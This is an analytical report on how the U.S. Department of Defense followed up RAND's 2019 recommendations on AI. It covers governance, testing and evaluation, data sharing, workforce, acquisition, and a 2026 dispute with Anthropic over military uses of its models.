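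On November 13, 2026, the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported that existing programs would continue and mentioned no change in the office's powers or its position under Michael. Cameron Stanley still runs it, with Mapes as his deputy.

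RAND's complaint about visibility still applies, but to a different problem. The central office's mission is clearer than in 2019, when people were unsure what the office was for, but outsiders cannot easily find out who is responsible for its best-known program, the Maven Smart System. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven and that the office's website had stopped naming any leaders except Stanley and Mapes.

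### What became of the recommendations

| Recommendation | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| S-1, Option 1: authority over the services' AI budgets and staff | Dropped |
| S-1, Option 2: a council, and a central AI body in each service | Partly adopted |
| T-1: a five-year road map with baselines and metrics | Partly adopted |
| T-2: the same for each service | Partly adopted |
| T-3: regular reviews of all AI investments | Partly adopted |
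| T-4: regular technical workshops | Partly adopted, in another form |

In 2020, the Pentagon's chief information officer described to the inspector general's auditors an AI steering group with a working group and nine subcommittees under it. This was the closest equivalent to the council RAND proposed. It provided a place to coordinate but did not give each service a strong AI body of its own.

On metrics, GAO found some improvement by 2022. It checked nine AI strategies and plans for "activities, milestones, and performance measures". One included them fully and the other eight partly. But because the category combines measures with activities, a plan could earn partial credit for listing activities without any performance measures. None of the nine fully described the resources needed, and four did not cover them at all. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to fix such gaps in future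 strategies, and issued a new data and AI strategy in November 2023 (Demarest 2023, *Pentagon debuts new data and AI strategy after Biden’s executive order*).

The 2026 strategy relies much more on measurement. Hegseth gave the CDAO 30 days to define metrics for how fast the seven projects deploy AI, with reports at least monthly after that, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The projects' leaders must also demonstrate progress every month to Michael and the deputy secretary, starting in July 2026, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). These checks are more frequent than anything RAND proposed, but they leave out much of what RAND wanted to know, and a tool that reaches users quickly may still do them little good.

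The Pentagon also did not follow RAND's advice to put enterprise AI first. Only two of the seven projects, GenAI.mil and one that builds AI agents for office systems, are clearly enterprise AI. Others cover drone swarms, battle management and simulation.

The services had made uneven progress on their own plans by early 2022. The Marine Corps was writing an AI road map and the Air Force was drafting a new strategy, while the Army planned no revision of its 2020 strategy.

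The portfolio reviews are the change most likely to have resulted from RAND's study. In the 2020 audit, the DoD Inspector General cited the study and agreed that the JAIC should collect regular reports on AI projects and that technical leaders should share lessons. The chief information officer then promised a review twice a year, starting in mid-2020. He also promised a collaboration strategy based on early and frequent contact with users and the services' program offices, rather than committing to RAND's workshop. The JAIC sent Congress a first inventory of AI activities in April 2021, but it left out classified work. A year later, GAO found no overall plan for completing the inventory.

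Even here, RAND was not the only influence. In April 2019, eight months before RAND published, the auditors had asked 23 parts of the Pentagon for lists of their AI projects. Four of the six elements the auditors wanted in the JAIC's rules also appear in the RAND study, but they had read the study while drawing up their list, so the overlap is not independent support for it.

RAND's influence is easiest to see in a dispute over whether the Pentagon should have a standard definition of AI. The auditors wanted one, at least so that the Pentagon could count its AI projects. The chief information officer resisted, citing RAND's doubts that a single definition would be workable or useful. The auditors said they disagreed with RAND. The Pentagon later pointed to a March 2020 memo that had adopted the definition in its 2018 strategy. That definition covers machines doing tasks that normally require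 human intelligence, which is too broad to settle the argument over the missile project.

The case that RAND caused the larger reorganizations is weaker. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up to advise on AI and defense, was making overlapping proposals at the time, and the chief information officer said he would consider RAND's advice alongside the commission's. The direct line to the deputy secretary that Congress created in 2021 had come up in RAND's interviews but was not in either of its options.

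## Testing, data and people

Any office that runs military AI needs a way to tell whether its systems work, data to build them, and people who understand them. RAND's other six recommendations dealt with these needs and with the gap between AI's developers and its users.

### Why RAND thought testing fell so far short

Tarraf and colleagues judged that methods for testing AI were "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications", especially for systems whose failure can kill people. They grouped these methods under the military term verification, validation, testing and evaluation (VVT&E). Designers use verification and validation to establish whether they can trust their design. Managers use testing and evaluation to check whether the system meets its requirements, and users draw on the results to decide whether to rely on it.

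Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a safety-critical control system, such as an autopilot, can never enter a dangerous state. They describe the system and its surroundings in equations, and the proof covers every case those equations allow, including cases nobody thought to test. But RAND found that the method usually did not scale, because the work grows rapidly with the size of the system.

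Simulation can handle larger systems but gives weaker assurance. If a system passes *n* independent trials without failing, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure. The result holds only if the trials resemble real use, and an enemy will look for conditions that the simulation left out.

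Machine learning also requires checking the training data, and RAND wrote that nobody yet knew quite what such a check should involve. If every launcher in a set of training pictures stands on sand, the model may learn to recognize deserts instead of launchers. Two interviewees pointed out that engineers must also test a model again after retraining, because retraining changes it. A system that they retrain every few days could need those 30,000 trials each time.

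The interviews support this finding better than they support most others in the study. In 16 federal interviews, technical staff said no reliable methods existed for testing AI. Five of the seven technical academics raised the same concern about machine learning. One government interviewee guessed that the big AI companies had better methods that they kept private, but RAND's industry interviewees also called the problem unsolved. Only one technical interviewee in government wanted the Pentagon to take more risks with AI whose safety nobody could guarantee.

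Several people in industry suggested monitoring a system while it runs and stopping it if something goes wrong. RAND objected that this works only if operators notice the fault early enough, the harm is manageable and they can do without the system. A bank whose software starts approving bad loans can absorb some losses and go back to human loan officers. If a warship's missile defense misreads an incoming missile, the crew may have seconds to notice, and switching the system off leaves the ship exposed. Monitoring works much better for a chatbot that drafts memos, since users can read the draft before they send it.

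In recommendation S-2, RAND asked the Pentagon to advance the science and practice of testing AI. DARPA and the services' laboratories would work on the theory, while the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center would coordinate the effort, write guidelines and keep Congress informed. Because the military was already deploying AI, RAND wanted it to adopt good interim practices before the theory was ready. In T-5, RAND proposed that every funded AI project have a budget for verification, validation, testing and evaluation, so that developers would plan for testing from the start. It did not say how large the budget should be, so even a very small one would meet the recommendation as written.

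### More test guidance, fewer testers

The Pentagon has written much more testing guidance since 2019. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on December 9, 2024, sets procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems under realistic combat conditions. For tests during development, the department issued the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) in February 2025 and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) that September. The Pentagon's test offices produced all three, although RAND had wanted the central AI office to take the lead.

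The science of testing AI lags behind the Pentagon's written guidance. The Department of Defense's undated web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as "still emerging". In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) urged the Pentagon to treat testing as a process that begins at the start of a system's life, rather than as a single event. They worked for MITRE, a nonprofit that supports the Pentagon's developmental test office. RAND had the same aim in recommendation T-5, and the need to repeat the advice six years later suggests that the practice was not yet routine.

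Less than six months after the combat-testing manual took effect, Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office that wrote it. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently checks whether new weapons work before they reach troops. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), Hegseth cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30, and the number later rose to 45. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that only 106 of the original posts were filled, so the office lost somewhat fewer people than posts. It also lost its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies.

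Hegseth said he was removing redundant work that the law did not require, and estimated savings of $300 million a year. The office's list of programs to oversee shrank from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Some of the programs no longer on the list had finished testing or ended. Even with the shorter list, the office went from about two programs per authorized civilian post to nearly four.

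Staff told GAO they had taken on more programs, some in unfamiliar fields, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. They had an interest in saying so, and GAO did not confirm a case of this. But a shortage of expertise is a particular problem for AI. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, part of its annual report, says that measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems takes skills in software integration and data analysis. The office planned to study what expertise the Pentagon's test workforce lacked after the cuts.

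Faster purchasing adds to the strain. By February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programs on the "middle tier" route, which skips some of the usual steps to field weapons sooner. Staff worried that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests. Military Times reported that Hegseth defended the general trade-off, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He was talking about all weapons, but only one technical interviewee in RAND's study took a similar position. There is a reasonable argument for it, since troops bear a risk when useful equipment arrives late.

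The latest test results cannot show whether the cuts did harm, because they cover all kinds of weapons and a fiscal year that ended only four months after Hegseth's order. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rates testing as adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four, about the same as over the previous nine years. One reason for the inadequate ratings was that the military had fielded systems before any operational test.

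In T-5, RAND wanted a test budget in every AI project, however small. DOT&E already does something similar when it checks that test plans have enough funding. In fiscal 2025, it rejected one test plan and one larger program test plan that lacked the resources to validate their simulations. The office has this leverage only over programs on its list.

General-purpose language models make testing harder in another way. Testers can list the conditions in which a launcher detector has to work, but not everything that 3 million people might ask a chatbot. Earlier results may no longer apply after the supplier updates the model, so RAND's warning about retraining still matters, though a company now often decides when the model changes.

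### Data that nobody could use

Much of the data that military AI would need did not exist in 2019. Storage and the bandwidth to bring sensor data back from the field were scarce, so older software kept only what somebody needed at the time, often as totals instead of raw records. A maintenance database might hold a monthly count of engine faults but not the temperature readings from before each fault, which a model would need to learn the warning signs.

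Getting hold of existing data was also slow. Some staff guarded data because it gave them influence or because sharing it might expose their work to scrutiny. Others feared that another office would suffer a security breach. Tarraf and colleagues heard that leaders or analysts often spent most of a year getting access, and that understanding the data could take another six months.

The Pentagon ran tens of thousands of software applications, and few of them could exchange data easily. Leaders sometimes saw different figures for the same thing from one briefing to the next. Missing documentation made this worse. In RAND's example, an Army database lists the number of tanks at a base with no indication of whether that means working tanks, tanks assigned to a certain unit or every tank on the site.

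Suppose one base has 60 tanks, 45 working, and another has 50, 30 working. If the first reports all its tanks and the second reports only those that work, a planning system will add 60 and 30 to get 90. The correct total is 110 for all tanks, or 75 for working ones. Collecting more figures in the same way would not fix the mistake, and an AI system trained on them would learn from inconsistent data.

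Both Project Maven and the JAIC's maintenance project had found that poor or missing data was a main barrier to progress. This is stronger evidence than general complaints because it comes from people who had tried to build something. RAND also warned that when contractors process military data, it may be unclear who owns the result, and the Pentagon may have to keep a supplier just to keep using its own information. DOT&E had a related problem in 2025. It relied on a contractor-managed repository, and GAO found that a work stoppage on a support contract disrupted DOT&E's access to test data for about two months.

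In recommendation S-3, RAND asked the Pentagon to treat data as a critical resource, collect and organize it systematically, and share it more while protecting it. The Pentagon had appointed its first chief data officer in August 2018, but RAND thought the whole organization would have to change its habits. In recommendation T-7, it suggested that this officer consider releasing some data sets to outside AI researchers. Companies had told RAND that sharing data led to publications and partnerships. One academic described the military's long-running health records as a gold mine, though other academics said privacy rules were already holding back AI research in health care.

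The Pentagon's October 2020 data strategy covered most of RAND's complaints. It aimed to make data visible, accessible, understandable, linked, trustworthy, interoperable and secure. GAO closed its recommendation on improving such strategies after the 2023 data and AI strategy came out, but a better strategy does not show that the databases improved.

Hegseth's January 2026 order against withholding data from the CDAO suggests that people were not already sharing it freely. RAND's interviewees thought that pressure from Congress to make the Pentagon's accounts auditable had improved financial data somewhat, but the Pentagon failed its department-wide audit for fiscal 2025, its eighth failure in a row. Auditors check accounts rather than training data, but enterprise AI for finance would rely on many of the same records.

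The Pentagon has released some data publicly, though not necessarily because of T-7. The Defense Innovation Unit helped publish labeled satellite images through its xView contest in 2018, before RAND's study. In 2021 it ran a similar contest in which researchers tried to detect illegal fishing in radar images. These releases show that sharing data this way is workable, at least for data that reveals little about military operations.

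### AI workers the Pentagon could not count

The Pentagon could not count its AI specialists because it had no job category for them. It classified people who worked on AI as operations researchers, program analysts, scientists, engineers or software developers. In 2019 the Army and Navy were considering a military specialty in AI, while the Air Force and Marine Corps were not. Some interviewees treated AI, software and cyber skills as nearly interchangeable. RAND disagreed, arguing that retraining can turn software engineers into machine-learning developers but not into experts in the field.

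The number of specialists the Pentagon needed depended on whether it planned to build AI or buy it. Building takes researchers and developers, while buying takes program managers who can judge a supplier's work. Interviewees disagreed about which to do, and RAND said the answer depended on the broader strategy. Without that decision, even an accurate headcount would be of limited use.

The Pentagon had difficulty recruiting AI specialists because it could not match industry salaries and took a long time to hire. RAND's industry interviewees said that AI specialists changed jobs every two to four years, while military careers are designed for long service and regular promotion. Many people still expected the Pentagon's mission and interesting problems to attract talent.

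In S-4, RAND called for "permeability", meaning that people could move easily between military, reserve, civilian and private-sector jobs, in careers that rewarded the experience instead of penalizing it. Universities already kept AI researchers by offering part-time posts and long leaves to work in industry. RAND also called for more openness, because a mission does little to attract recruits if people cannot talk about their work. The main objection came from interviewees in personnel policy, who thought the services already had enough flexibility in hiring and pay. RAND doubted that these powers could work on the scale required.

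*The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce* (Gehlhaus, Hodge and colleagues, 2021) returned to the problem. Diana Gehlhaus had also co-authored the RAND assessment, so the brief is more a continuation of RAND's argument than an independent check on it.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) provided stronger confirmation, finding that the Pentagon still could not fully identify its AI workforce or the jobs that required AI skills. The Pentagon had defined AI work roles and listed some relevant occupations, such as computer scientist. But it had not entered the roles in its personnel systems, created a qualification program or decided who should finish the work.

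GAO made three recommendations. The Pentagon planned to code the work roles by September 2026 and make other changes by March 2027, though it said it needed more money. As of September 2025, almost six years after RAND's study, the basic workforce count was unfinished. Two recommendations were open, and the third, on making workforce plans consistent, was partly addressed. The Pentagon had sent GAO no further information since August 2024.

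Individual services have gone further. In June 2025, the Army commissioned four technology executives from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab as lieutenant colonels in a new Army Reserve unit, Detachment 201, where they serve part-time alongside their civilian work. In December, it created an AI and machine-learning specialty for officers, which gives at least some of its specialists a recognizable career.

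Detachment 201 is a clear but very small example of permeability, and it brings in senior executives rather than the technical staff RAND mostly had in mind. It also risks conflicts of interest, since Palantir and OpenAI supply AI to the Pentagon. The Marine Corps had tried a lower-profile version in 2019, with a volunteer auxiliary that let civilian cyber experts help without going through ordinary military training.

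Several senior leaders left the Pentagon's central AI office, the CDAO, in 2025, and Cameron Stanley, who took over in January 2026, was its fourth permanent head since 2022. RAND expected AI specialists to come and go, and did not want them to stay for their whole careers. But turnover helps only if the office can replace the experience it loses.

### Buying AI from companies

Interviewees complained that the Pentagon's purchasing system dated from the Cold War and suited hardware that changed slowly. One said that even "rapid" purchases could take two years. Another compared AI to perishable goods that wilt before they arrive. A newer software pathway let developers release a basic version and improve it repeatedly, which fits AI better, but RAND thought it was too early to know whether the pathway would work. The Pentagon has since made it the normal route for software-heavy programs.

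RAND also found that AI researchers in different parts of the Pentagon mostly learned about one another's work through personal contacts. Links between developers and users were rare or absent. In recommendation T-6, RAND asked every Pentagon agency to create or strengthen such links. For enterprise AI, it suggested groups of users in fields such as finance and health care. For military uses, it said each service could have an experimental unit to test new technology, including AI, from early sketches to late prototypes.

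The case for RAND's recommendation T-6 is strong because developers need to know how a tool fails in use before they can improve it. But some interviewees resisted formal channels between research organizations because they expected more meetings and little benefit. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, now plans to use data from early versions of systems in service as well as from developers' own tests. That would connect users to testers, which is only part of what RAND wanted.

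Commercial models have eased several of these problems. The Pentagon can use a model without hiring the researchers who trained it. Staff can also build simple agents on GenAI.mil, so for some office tasks the users are now also the developers. But the engineers who can change the underlying model work for the supplier, and the Pentagon still needs its own experts to choose models, test them and recognize when suppliers overstate their claims.

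Dependence on suppliers has also led to disputes over what the military may do with their products. RAND's interviewees had worried that public unease about military AI would discourage companies from working with the Pentagon at all. In early 2026, the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic, an existing supplier that makes the Claude models. Anthropic refused to permit their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on access for all lawful purposes. In late February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, after which Anthropic sued.

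The Pentagon argued that the law and military commanders, not a private company, should determine how the armed forces use a tool. One of Anthropic's arguments, which RAND would have recognized, was that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement. Better testing could help establish how reliable a model is, but it would not settle who decides how the military uses it.
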